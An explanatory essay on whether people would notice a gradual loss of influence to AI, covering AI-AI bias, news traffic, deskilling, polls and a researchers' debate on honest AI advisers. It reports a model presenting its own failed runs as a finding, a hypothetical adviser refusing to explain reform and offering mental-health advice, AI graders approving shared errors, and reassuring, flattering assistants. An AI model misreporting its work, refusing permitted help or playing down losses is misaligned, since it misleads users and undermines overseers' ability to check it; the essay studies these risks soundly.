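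*AI-AI Bias* (Laurito et al., 2024) found that models prefer AI-written text, which could add to the risk that everyone misses the same things. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that models chose AI-written product descriptions 26 to 59 percentage points more often than human judges did. Every model tested chose GPT-4's descriptions over human ones at least 77% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

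Żatuchin then tested whether each model especially favored its own writing. Averaged over products, papers and films, this preference was about 2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. The data would probably have revealed a preference of 4 points or more. The models instead shared a preference for AI writing in general. If one assistant passed over a resident's letter, the resident would therefore gain little if readers used a different assistant. However, the models are old, and the order of the two descriptions often affected their choices more than the text did. In a typical comparison, the order decided the choice for about 40% of items, which suggests that many of these preferences were shallow.

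Newer models can also misjudge their own results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. An earlier report in the series, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), describes how GPT-6 Astra set up an experiment badly, so that 22% of runs could not return an answer. The model then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

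Other researchers have found that models acting as judges favour their own text, but this bias seems to weaken when there is a definite right answer. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, offered four models corrections to drafts that had broken an instruction, such as a word limit. A simple program had confirmed that each correction worked. The models showed little or no extra resistance to correcting their own drafts. This result may not apply to questions such as whether a council still governs its town, which no program can settle.

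Shared errors make it harder to use one AI system to check another. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, the graders overrated less accurate models because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have made the same mistake. A second AI can catch errors that only the first makes, but it will tend to approve the errors they share, which are the only ones that can mislead everyone at once.

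### Fewer people finding things out

An AI answer about a council usually relies on reporting by somebody who went to the meeting. If AI answers take away the readers who pay for that reporting, directly or through advertising, every AI system will have less to summarise.

Google searches sent 40% fewer readers to hundreds of publishers in July 2026 than a year earlier, according to figures from the analytics company Chartbeat reported in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). That decline was twice as steep as the previous year's. *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%* (Southern, 2026) reports a similar loss at one large American publisher. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the UK's competition regulator that the share of people who clicked through had fallen by as much as 89% (Abu-Fadel, 2026). That figure is DMG's worst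 case, and the company wanted the regulator to act.

None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that American visits to top news sites fell from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. But the starting month included a presidential election, and August is usually quiet. *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing* (Clarkson-Bennett, 2026) argues that AI is not the root cause of publishers' lost traffic, because the number of people going straight to their sites or searching for them by name was already falling. AI answers don't easily explain why people would stop typing in a newspaper's address. But they can make recovery harder, because chatbots send publishers few readers compared with search, as *Axios says AI is breaking the link economy* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) notes.

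Lost visits are also an imperfect measure of lost reporting. Ziff Davis mostly publishes about technology, games and shopping, so it can lose readers looking for laptop reviews without any town losing its council reporter. Stories about council procedure never attracted many searches. At a general newspaper, though, popular articles help pay for unpopular ones, so a fall in visits to its recipes may lead it to cut its council reporter.

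In the ten-outlet illustration, closing five of the outlets would raise the chance that everyone misses the trend from 2.8% to 17%, even if the other five never used AI. If those five shared the AI system, the chance would be 33%.

AI search could help some small outlets. Ezra Eeman of WAN-IFRA, an association of news publishers, told the Reuters Institute that small outlets can appear in AI answers when they have information that few others hold, particularly about local subjects. Marchal and colleagues think that AI could also bring in sources that archives have neglected, for example by transcribing oral traditions. A resident who speaks little English might read a translated account of a meeting that no newspaper in their own language covered. These gains in variety depend on someone having recorded the information, and a small newspaper earns nothing from appearing in an AI answer unless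 readers click or the AI company pays.

### The skill of checking

Reporters and residents also need to be able to judge what they find. Handing that work to AI, a form of cognitive offloading, could weaken this ability if they stop practising it. Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, described in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025). Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it.

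A third group used a version that gave teacher-written hints instead of full answers. These students did even better during practice, and the harm to their exam results largely disappeared. How people use AI can matter more than whether they use it. The study covered only a few lessons in one school subject, and its students were still learning a skill that a working journalist already has.

In *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) tested a task closer to checking the news. They asked 91 university students to research whether the nanoparticles in sunscreen are safe and then advise a friend. Students who used ChatGPT found the task easier than those who used Google, but gave weaker reasons for their advice. The study covered only one task, so it doesn't show a lasting loss of skill. The students used a 2023 chatbot, and a current one might have shown them better arguments.

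Experienced professionals may lose skills too. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to highlight adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study did not assign patients at random, so a busier schedule or a different mix of patients could explain part of the fall. The AI also analysed images rather than writing text, but the task was still to notice something easy to overlook, and the doctors had done it thousands of times.

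Marchal and colleagues add that an assistant that solves problems before people have put them into words could weaken curiosity, the habit of noticing gaps in one's own knowledge. None of these experiments measured that effect. Curiosity may be the most important skill for detecting a loss of influence, because nobody asks reporters to find out how often a council changes its drafts, so a reporter has to wonder about it first.

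If handing work to AI lowered each outlet's chance of spotting the trend from 30% to 20%, the chance that ten independent outlets would all miss it would rise from about 3% to 11%, even if no AI system hid anything. But a reporter who lets AI transcribe a four-hour meeting could spend the afternoon phoning council members, which would raise that outlet's chance. Editors would find it hard to tell which was happening, because the newsroom would publish more articles in either case. The difference would show when an AI summary left something out and a reporter had to find the omission by reading the minutes.

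## Are people failing to notice today?

Americans have become more worried about AI's effects on society as more of them have used it. About 49% now use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, according to Pew figures reported in *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society* (Mitchell, 2026). Meanwhile, public opinion has turned sharply against the technology. If AI were already reassuring people about its effects, worry should have fallen as use grew. The rise in worry is the strongest evidence against the argument, because the second premise requires AI-mediated information to leave people calmer than they should be.

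### Worry has grown along with use

Pew first asked Americans in 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. About twice as many were concerned as excited then, and more than five times as many (52% to 9%) in June 2026 (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). Pew described AI slightly differently in 2021, but that probably doesn't explain such a large change.

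Roser also looked at surveys by Gallup, Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. The wording affected the results. Only 9% answered positively in the Pew and Gallup surveys, which offered a middle option, while 34% told Quinnipiac that they expected AI to do more good than harm. But in all five surveys, more Americans were negative than positive about AI.

In a late September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said it was developing too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

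The poll followed a wave of alarming headlines. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) traces them largely to 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, then said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade. But Pew had already found in June that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, so the headlines probably didn't create that belief. They may have had more effect on responses to a Quinnipiac poll in September, in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

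Some of the loudest warnings came from staff at companies that profit from AI. This also weakens one reason to expect reassurance, which is that these companies have a motive to play down AI's dangers.

### Other countries are less worried

Americans are unusually negative about AI. Gallup and Microsoft surveyed 37 countries and found that bad feelings about AI outweighed good ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in the Netherlands, Canada, the UK and New Zealand were also among the most worried. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, said this worry seemed to be a Western phenomenon, although he had not seen results for Germany or France.

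Outside the United States, good feelings about AI were generally more common in countries where more people used it. This would support the argument if AI is reassuring people, but people in those countries may instead expect to gain more from it, such as medical advice they could not otherwise get. Diego-Rosell suggests that people's answers may also reflect how worried they already are about life in general.

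### Does using AI make people less worried?

Gallup found that people who used AI more often generally trusted it more and worried about it less. An example with invented numbers shows how this finding and the American trend can both be true, even though they seem contradictory.

| | Users who worry | Non-users who worry | Share who use AI | Everyone who worries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 40% | 60% | 33% | 53% |
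| Two years later | 50% | 70% | 49% | 60% |

Worry rises between the two surveys as AI use spreads, even though users are 20 points less worried than non-users in both. If use had stayed at 33%, 63% of people would have been worried in the second survey. So if using AI caused the gap, its spread kept worry about three points lower than it otherwise would have been, and nobody could see this from the national trend.

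But Gallup's comparison does not show that AI caused the difference. Diego-Rosell calls the question of cause the biggest one still unanswered, because people who already trust AI may be more willing to use it. Jobs and income could also explain both the trust and the use. A well-paid office worker might use AI every day and feel secure because of savings, while a warehouse worker might have little use for a chatbot and more reason to fear automation. Researchers could compare people with similar jobs and incomes, but those people might still differ in temperament.

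The same problem affects claims that AI makes people more hostile to it. *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out* (Wilkins, 2026) describes familiarity with AI and negative feelings about it rising together, but this does not show that learning about AI turned anyone against it.

An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to use AI for several months and measuring their worry before and after. A fall in worry would not necessarily be a mistake, since someone who has watched a chatbot fail at simple tasks may have good reason to worry less. To show that people were falsely reassured, researchers would also need a record of their actual influence, such as the council minutes in the experiment proposed earlier.

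### What people are worried about

Most of the polls ask about AI in general, and people can fear AI without thinking that they are losing influence. For example, ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) lists dangers such as an unstoppable disease designed by AI, a nuclear war, and an AI that turns the Earth into paper-clip factories, and someone could fear any of these while still believing that voters run the country.

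Anger about data centres is more practical. Opponents commonly complain about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that data centres became prominent in major political races as the November 2026 midterm elections approached.

This opposition shows that people can notice an effect of AI and make it a political issue. But residents might raise the same complaints about a chemical plant, which they could oppose without any view about AI. People can also notice data centres without noticing that AI helps write their laws. Anyone in Kingsland could have formed an opinion about data centres, but hardly anyone knew that a chatbot had drafted the local rules on them. Restricting data centres might slow AI down a little and give people practice at organising, but they would not learn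 from it how their council writes its laws.

The AP-NORC poll comes closer to the question of influence. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That shows what people want, but not whether they think they are losing control. The demand for human control might also be easy to meet formally, since Kingsland's city manager reviewed the AI drafts and its council voted on them. Still, a public that wants human control would probably listen to anyone with good evidence that it was being lost.

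Another 39% said that neither main party could be trusted to handle AI well. They may feel that voting gives them little say over the technology, or they may just dislike politicians. Ortutay and Sanders quote a Utah science teacher, Stephanie Stewart, who complained that the government was letting AI companies do "whatever they want". Her complaint is about who holds power, so it comes closer to recognising a loss of influence than a fear of extinction does.

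*human empowerment in an ai society*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes power passing to a few people from everyone losing influence at once. When power passes to a few people, there is an obvious target for blame, such as a president or a company. There may be nobody to blame when everyone loses influence, so complaints about powerful companies could become common while people still fail to notice this broader loss.

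Party loyalty probably explains some of the worry too. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks very serious. President Donald Trump, a Republican, has opposed slowing AI down, and some people may be following their party's leaders instead of judging the evidence for themselves.

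A more direct approach is to ask people how much say they have. The American National Election Studies, an academic survey, has asked since the 1950s whether people like the respondent have any say in what the government does. In the 1990s, long before today's chatbots, far more Americans felt they had no say than in the 1950s. A rise in that feeling today would therefore show that people had noticed an effect of AI only if they also connected their lack of influence to work and decisions that AI had taken over.

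### The idea reaches a mass audience

Some people have now heard that explanation. On 19 October 2026, CBS News, a major American broadcaster, covered gradual disempowerment in Shaun Raviv's *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. Researchers told CBS that the time to prepare is now, and one called the problem "civilization-scale". The headline suggests that CBS expected the idea to be new to most of its audience.

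The report is evidence against any claim that the media would keep the idea from the public. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence*, published a day later, points out that the paper by Kulveit and colleagues describes a scenario without giving a probability or timetable, and does not show that a society-wide loss has occurred. Readers therefore learned only that such a loss might happen and what to look for, which could help them make sense of a story like Kingsland's.

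If people have lost little influence so far, there is little for them to miss, so today's polls are a weak test. In the toy model, suppose people have lost 5% of their influence and get a third of their information through AI. If AI hides a fraction of the loss equal to the size of the loss, here 5%, people miss only about 1.7% of the loss. If they got 80% of their information through AI, they would still miss only 4% of it.

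If distortion grows with the loss of influence, people should see the early stages clearly, so widespread worry in 2026 does not refute this version of the argument. But an argument compatible with both worry and calm predicts very little, so its supporters should say in advance what would prove them wrong. For example, they could accept that they were wrong if councils in many AI-dependent towns stopped changing their drafts and most residents noticed within a few years. The polls are much better evidence against the stronger claim that AI is already keeping the public calm.

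### What people can notice for themselves

People can notice some signs of lost influence without a news report or chatbot, such as when they lose a job, get no answer to an appeal, or meet an official who cannot explain a decision because software made it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running day and night on the nearby interstate. He still has his job, so his fear is a forecast and probably draws on things he has read or heard, but he would experience losing the job directly.

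Different losses produce very different signs.

| What changes | What people may notice directly | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces workers | Lost jobs and unanswered applications | Whether AI was the cause, and how common the losses are |
| Workers supervise AI instead of doing the work | New duties, which may feel like a promotion | That the employer could now manage without them |
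| AI decides individual cases | Refusals that nobody can explain | Whether refusals have become more common |
| AI drafts laws | An occasional strange rule | Who wrote the rest, and whether anyone changed it |
| AI produces most culture | Less work for writers and musicians | That people have less influence over which ideas spread |

The second row already has some support. An MIT report from April 2026 covered more than 20 companies, where, according to EconoTimes, workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less time operating processes by hand. The report found no consistent change in the skills they needed. It did not measure their bargaining power, which could fall even if they enjoyed the new work.

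Supervising AI can also give people a false sense of control. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in a position paper that people may pay less attention when an AI agent keeps asking them to approve its actions. Each "yes" that Kingsland's city manager gave ChatGPT was a decision, and someone making dozens of these decisions a day could easily feel in charge. But feeling in charge is a poor guide to being in charge, since Claude users rated disempowering conversations more highly than average.

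People are most likely to discover a loss of influence when they try to use it. A union that strikes and sees production continue learns at once that its members matter less than they did. If it never strikes, it may not find out. People who are well paid and well looked after have little reason to strike or appeal, so people discover relative disempowerment this way less often than a loss of influence that leaves them poor.

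Voters would get even less warning that they had lost influence. They influence policy as a group, but in a city of 20,000 people, one ballot almost never decides an election. If the winner stopped having any effect on policy, no voter could tell from personal experience alone.

People learn much more from their experiences when they compare them. Suppose a benefits office used to grant 40% of appeals, and a resident thinks there is an even chance that it now grants only 20%. One refusal is weak evidence that the office has become stricter, because most appeals failed under the old system too. It raises the odds only from even to 4 to 3. If 20 people compare their results and four succeeded, the odds rise to about 6 to 1. If 50 people compare and ten succeeded, the odds rise to about 97 to 1.

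This assumes that the people comparing results are typical, but those who lost are more likely to turn up. They could learn a lot without AI by meeting in a waiting room or at a union branch. But if 50 of them each asked a chatbot at home whether the refusal was normal, they could all get accurate answers about the rules and never learn that 40 of them had lost.

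## Would honest AI advisers warn people in time?

With access to the office's figures, a better adviser could have told each of those 50 people not only the rules but also that appeals now succeed half as often as they used to. The main theoretical objection to the argument about AI-mediated information is that AI might be how people discover they are losing influence, because anyone could ask an expert AI what is happening to their society and what to do about it.

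### Why people would ask

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made this objection in an online debate about Kulveit and colleagues' paper. He assumes that developers have achieved intent alignment at little extra cost. Anyone deciding how to run a company or a government could then ask a capable AI where each option would lead, and would choose a different option if the AI predicted that one would leave humans with no control. Greenblatt finds it hard to believe that people with such an adviser would never consult it about this.

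Powerful people, such as a company's directors or a government minister, have selfish reasons to ask their AI advisers whether a new structure would take their organisation out of their hands. Greenblatt thinks such people are too shrewd to hand an organisation to an AI that no longer answers to them. They would also insist that any AI running the organisation be honest with them. If a few organisations escaped human control anyway, other people's AI advisers would point this out, and the courts could step in.

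None of this requires public spirit, because each person only has to protect their own position. If Greenblatt is right, the second premise is false, since AI would report the loss instead of understating it. The situation described in the first premise would then help people notice the loss, because the more information came through AI, the sooner they would know.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that people will understand a slow loss of influence much better once it has begun, and can then use powerful AI to work on it. A sudden takeover would not give them that chance, so he would leave most work on gradual disempowerment until later.

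Extra time helps only if people use it before they reach a point of no return. Mowshowitz likes the idea of asking an aligned AI how to prevent disempowerment, though only as a fallback, because people may take irreversible steps first. For example, once a developer has released a very powerful model to the public, nobody may be able to withdraw it, and even a correct warning from an adviser a month later would be of little use. Mowshowitz also thinks the point of no return could easily come sooner than the five to ten years that one summary of the paper suggests for the whole process.

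### Who would hear the warning?

Greenblatt concludes that some people would keep their power, though he accepts that many others might be deluded. He also thinks it plausible that a few people would use AI to seize power and hide what they were doing, partly by denying everyone else honest advisers or by tampering with the advice. But he rejects the idea that very powerful people would fail to ask their AI advisers before anyone had managed to deceive them.

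Davidson takes a similar view. If developers solve alignment, he expects owners of capital, heads of government and the leaders of AI companies to stay in control, because they could get truthful AI and would want it. He guesses that everyone losing influence despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is a rough judgement he made after a couple of days with the paper, and nobody has data that could test it.

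Even if both are right, detection could still fail, because a small elite that gains from the public's loss of influence would not want to reverse it. Suppose a thousand people run a country's ministries and AI companies, and each has an honest adviser. They would all know that parliament had become a formality, but the other thirty million people might get their news from assistants that the thousand control. The objection is therefore strong against the claim that nobody would know, but much weaker against the claim that most people would not.

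Secrets are hard to keep among a thousand people. Some would fall out with the rest, and could leak conversations with an honest adviser that would be excellent evidence. An elite also gives the public someone to blame. People would probably notice power passing to a few more easily than they would notice everyone losing it, as long as there is still some way to inform the public.

Ordinary people would be safer with honest advisers of their own. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), Greenblatt proposes that governments require AI developers to give other companies deep access to their models, including the ability to retrain them. Those companies could then compete to sell versions that serve the user's interests, without the security risks of publishing the models. A residents' association could buy an assistant that always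 reported who had drafted a proposal, even if the original developer saw no market for one. The versions would still share any blind spots inherited from the same underlying model.

### Leaders who serve their institutions

Jan Kulveit replied that Greenblatt overestimates how freely leaders act. A chief executive or prime minister has personal aims, but also responds to pressure from every side and works to keep the institution strong in return for status and money. Kulveit thinks leaders make this bargain mostly unconsciously. If so, a chief executive will ask an adviser how to beat a competitor long before asking who is really in charge of the company.

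Steven Byrnes, another researcher in the debate, argued that an AI's advice depends heavily on the question it is asked. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American officials made it illegal for some laboratories to test for the virus. An AI would have advised against this if asked whether it was a good idea, but Byrnes doubts that anyone would have asked that. Junior officials would have asked about the standard procedure, and senior ones would have asked which decision was least likely to embarrass them. An honest AI could have answered both questions well without prompting anyone to lift the ban.

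The same could happen in a city hall, where a manager who asks for a draft ordinance gets only the draft. A well-designed AI, like a good human lawyer, would warn a client about a dangerous step without being asked. But a slow loss of influence gives it little to react to. Each draft is harmless, and an assistant that sees only one manager's requests may not know how often the council has changed such drafts over ten years.

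Kulveit also pointed out that developers do not currently try to align AI with each individual user. He imagined a citizen whose honest AI adviser confirms that the country is heading towards disempowerment and that only sweeping reform of the government would prevent it. The adviser then declines to explain how to achieve that reform and offers mental health advice instead, because its rules forbid helping anyone to destabilise the government.

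The citizen in this example still received the warning. Rules of this kind could keep people from noticing their loss of influence only if they restrict what an assistant says about the problem as well as the remedy. That could happen for ordinary reasons. A government might tell its civil servants' AI assistant not to comment on policy, just as it tells the civil servants themselves. The assistant could then summarise a decade of votes but decline to say that the votes no longer mattered.

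Kulveit's doubts about leaders extend to their formal powers. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, still collects money in the king's name, although he has almost no say in how much it collects or where the money goes. Another participant objected that English kings did notice they were losing power, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. That is a fair objection to using the monarchy as a model of unnoticed loss, but the surviving titles do show that official language can long outlast the arrangement it describes. An AI adviser would easily recognise the monarchy's loss of power because historians have written so much about it, but it would have far less information about a council that stopped making its own decisions last year.

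### Two teams in competition

David Krueger, another author of the original paper, replied with an example. Two teams of people and AI systems compete, and whichever is more powerful at the end of the week survives. The people in team A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Those in team B ask for the same, but only if they are sure to stay in charge. Krueger predicts that team A will survive, but its people will no longer be in control.

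Greenblatt questioned whether only one team has to survive and whether team B's condition puts it at much of a disadvantage. Team B's AI could compete just as hard as team A's, as long as it kept its people alive and let them decide in the end how to use what it had gained. He thinks that if the AI is aligned, the disadvantage would be so small that team B would win nearly half the time.

He also considered what would happen if nobody had solved alignment. Suppose team B starts anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, with every position equally likely. It spends one month on alignment, which gives it a 50% chance of success. To win the race it needs a lead of more than a month, which it has in two cases out of six. Its chance of winning with its people in charge is then

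2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6.

That is a third of its original chance, but Greenblatt would call the result a failure of alignment and not gradual disempowerment.

He traced the disagreement to whether staying in charge sets people back once or repeatedly. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. If two teams start with half the power each and team B loses a tenth of its power once, it keeps about 47% of the combined total from then on. If it instead loses 1% of its power relative to team A every week, its share falls to 37% after a year and 7% after five. Krueger expects repeated setbacks, because once AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits for people to hold one will keep falling behind.

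In Krueger's example, people can still detect their loss of influence, and the problem is whether they can act on it. The people in team B know what they are trying to keep and what they give up to keep it. Those in team A could ask their AI whether they would still be in charge next week and get an honest no, but they might go ahead anyway because they feared team B. Duvenaud argues in Wiblin's interview that competition produces a race to the bottom even among people with perfectly aligned AI. This is also a problem of action, because everyone in such a race may see where it leads.

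However, competition can indirectly make a society's loss of influence harder to detect. Krueger expects thorough checks on whether an AI is trustworthy to remain very expensive, so teams that skip them will gain an advantage. Even if those teams' AI advisers happened to be honest, the people relying on them would not know.

### When people prefer a reassuring adviser

Davidson also tried to make the strongest case against his own view. His scenario has about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of firms that adapt AI systems for particular customers. The systems do not seek power, but they increasingly pursue goals that have no value to people. Those who deploy them freely get ahead of those who hold back. Those who get ahead want to think well of themselves, so they come to believe that AI deserves to follow its own preferences, or that nobody needs to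 care what happens in 20 years.

In this scenario, most people choose AI that plays down what humanity is losing. Some companies still sell more truthful systems, but others deny that these are more truthful. Users of the reassuring systems ignore rigorous studies of their flaws and treat warnings as attacks on their status. Developers do less research into what people are losing, because the findings make them look bad, and some stop offering truthful answers on certain subjects. The reassuring systems remain accurate wherever users can check them.

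The story fills a gap in the four-premise argument, which is why AI would lean towards reassurance. It would do so because customers choose it, even if nobody planned it. The story also shows how independent sources might fail even if they survive, because most people have decided not to believe them, and why an AI's accurate answers about train times or tax law would be poor evidence that it is honest about society.

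Davidson asks why the elite in this story would not see the danger and stop it. He answers that hundreds of officials, owners and senior staff would have to agree, many would distrust one another, and none would expect to die as a result. He then considers a version in which developers know how to make AI truthful but find that flattery sells better. A company unwilling to admit this, even internally, might end up with no truthful AI for its own staff and owners.

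He finds both versions coherent, and the second more convincing than he expected, but thinks neither is likely. Cultures often change radically as older generations die, but he expects people in this future not to die off. He also expects power to be concentrated enough for leaders to coordinate. Developers must make AI truthful on subjects that customers can check, and he thinks this honesty may carry over to subjects they can't check. Employees would have strong reasons to want the truth and could run truthful models inside the company.

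The evidence on what customers want from AI is mixed. Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, as Davidson's story would predict. But Americans have grown more worried about AI while using it more, so they have not so far chosen reassurance about it.

A participant in the debate over Davidson's critique compared the situation to eighteenth-century France. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire although he attacked its privileges. The participant suspected that the court would have preferred an equally witty flatterer, but there was none. AI could supply flattering advisers as clever and entertaining as honest ones. The participant was still hopeful, because honest content would be just as cheap to make. If people liked it better, even a small group of backers could produce enough of it to compete.

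People who want honest advice might also protect those who don't want it. Byrnes doubted this would work for problems that need nearly everyone's cooperation. If half the relevant leaders let their AI systems negotiate a treaty to end a dangerous race and the other half refuse, the race continues. Recognising a loss of influence may need fewer people at first, because a minority with good evidence can persuade others. In Davidson's story, the minority fails to persuade the majority, who hear the evidence as an insult.

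### How good would the advice be?

An honest adviser could argue openly, and open arguments changed minds far more than eight weeks of hidden ones did. It might also correct false beliefs, as chatbots did in the experiments on conspiracy theories. But the researchers in those experiments knew which beliefs were false, and nobody has a settled answer to whether a council still governs its town. A resident of Kingsland who suspected in April 2026 that a machine was writing the city's laws would have sounded like a conspiracy theorist, because the evidence was still in one man's chat history. An honest chatbot that was very good at correcting false beliefs might have talked the resident out of a suspicion that was largely true.

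An adviser also needs good judgement about questions that no quick test can settle. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured something close to this by asking AI models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and scored them again. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had confidently scored at least two points apart.

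The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and nearly all the models scored close enough to that for the difference to be luck. The test used so few pairs that each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, which is too much to rank the models reliably. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though both did very well on general tests of practical work.

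The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. Agreement among the researchers was just 53% before Baig and colleagues had them talk to each other and kept only their confident judgements. People deciding whether to trust an AI's plan for restoring human influence would probably disagree at least as much. Choosing research proposals is also harder than reporting that a council has stopped amending its drafts, so weak judgement is a bigger problem for planning a remedy than for giving a simple warning.

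AI does better when researchers can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems devise training methods to reduce ten faults that public tests already measure, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods reduced them significantly. With a good test of whether AI plays down people's loss of influence, automated researchers might be able to fix that fault too. Without one, companies could have models with excellent honesty scores and still not know whether those models play down lost influence.

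Models are also getting better at reasoning about questions that experiments can't settle. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests of this ability. The largest part of the index compares models' ratings of arguments, on subjects such as philosophy and the risks of AI, with those of expert researchers. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and the realistic maximum is about 91. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024.

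That trend supports Greenblatt and Davidson, because advisers could become good at this kind of reasoning while people still have most of their influence. It is weaker evidence that the advice would be honest, because a system that can tell a strong argument from a weak one can also produce a strong argument for staying calm.

### Checking one adviser with another

Someone who doubts an adviser's reassurance will often find it easiest to ask another AI. A calculation with invented numbers shows when this helps. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 50% chance that the council has lost its independence. An honest adviser gives the right answer 90% of the time, but there is a 30% chance that the adviser instead always says all is well.

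| What the resident hears | Odds that it is right |
|---|---|
| Reassurance from an adviser known to be honest | 9 to 1 |
| Reassurance from an adviser that may lean | 2.5 to 1 |
| Reassurance from two advisers that lean together or not at all | 2.8 to 1 |
| Reassurance from two advisers whose leanings are unrelated | 6.3 to 1 |
| A warning from an adviser that may lean | 9 to 1 |

If an AI adviser might be biased towards reassurance, consulting a second one barely helps when the same cause would bias both. A warning is still as informative as one from an adviser known to be honest, because an adviser with this bias never gives one. In a society where every suspected bias ran towards reassurance, people could therefore take warnings seriously without settling which systems to trust. They would lose this advantage if some systems raised false alarms, perhaps because they were trained on alarmed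 writing about AI or because a political group wanted to stir up anger.

Governments would face the same problem. In Davidson's story, two countries want their AI systems to confirm that each will keep an agreement. To do this, one country's AI would have to inspect the other AI's code and training data for anything hidden. The second country refuses because it hasn't checked the inspecting AI and fears that AI would leak its secrets. Neither country can go first, so they fail to agree.

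People can escape this circle only with a test whose result does not depend on trusting an AI. One such test looks for contradictions. Cooper and colleagues ask a model for the probability of an event, and ask a separate copy for the probability that both that event and another will happen. The second number should never be higher. A resident could ask how likely the council is to reject a draft next year, and then, in a new conversation, how likely it is that there will be a public protest next year and that the council will then reject a draft before the year ends. If the second answer were higher, the resident would know, without help from AI, not to rely on either.

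Predictions test an adviser's honesty better than consistency does, since an adviser could understate every loss without contradicting itself. The resident could ask how many of the next 50 drafts the council will amend, write the answer down, and count the amended drafts in the minutes a year later. If the adviser predicted 15 and the council amended two, anyone could see that the adviser had overstated the members' influence.

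## How could a society measure its loss of influence without depending on AI?

A resident can count a council's amended drafts by hand. A society would need similar counts for its economy, culture and government that people could produce even if every AI system made the same mistake. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures in all three areas but don't say who should collect them. The table lists six of their measures, who might collect each one, and how it could mislead.

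| Measure | What it captures | Who could collect it | How it could look healthy while influence falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of national income | How much production depends on paid human work | Statistics offices | Very high pay for a few people hides the loss of most jobs |
| AI's share of national income | How much production AI does | Statistics offices, from company accounts | Companies record AI's output as ordinary profit |
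| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Who steers businesses | Auditors | A manager signs every decision, so all of them count as human |
| Share of popular culture made mainly by people | Who creates what others see and hear | Streaming services and libraries | People perform what AI wrote |
| Complexity of laws | Whether citizens can understand the rules | Law schools | AI drafts short, clear laws that nobody amends |
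| Effect of votes and consultations on policy | Whether the public can change outcomes | Political scientists, from archives | Officials consult people only on minor matters |

Labour's share is the easiest measure to start with. In the United States it has stayed at about 60% for more than a century, so a lasting fall would stand out. It would also drop in a case of relative disempowerment, when people live comfortably on benefits or dividends. But a company that pays 100 people £50,000 each could replace 90 of them with AI and pay the other ten £500,000 each. Its wage bill and labour's share would stay the same.

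### Turning influence into a number

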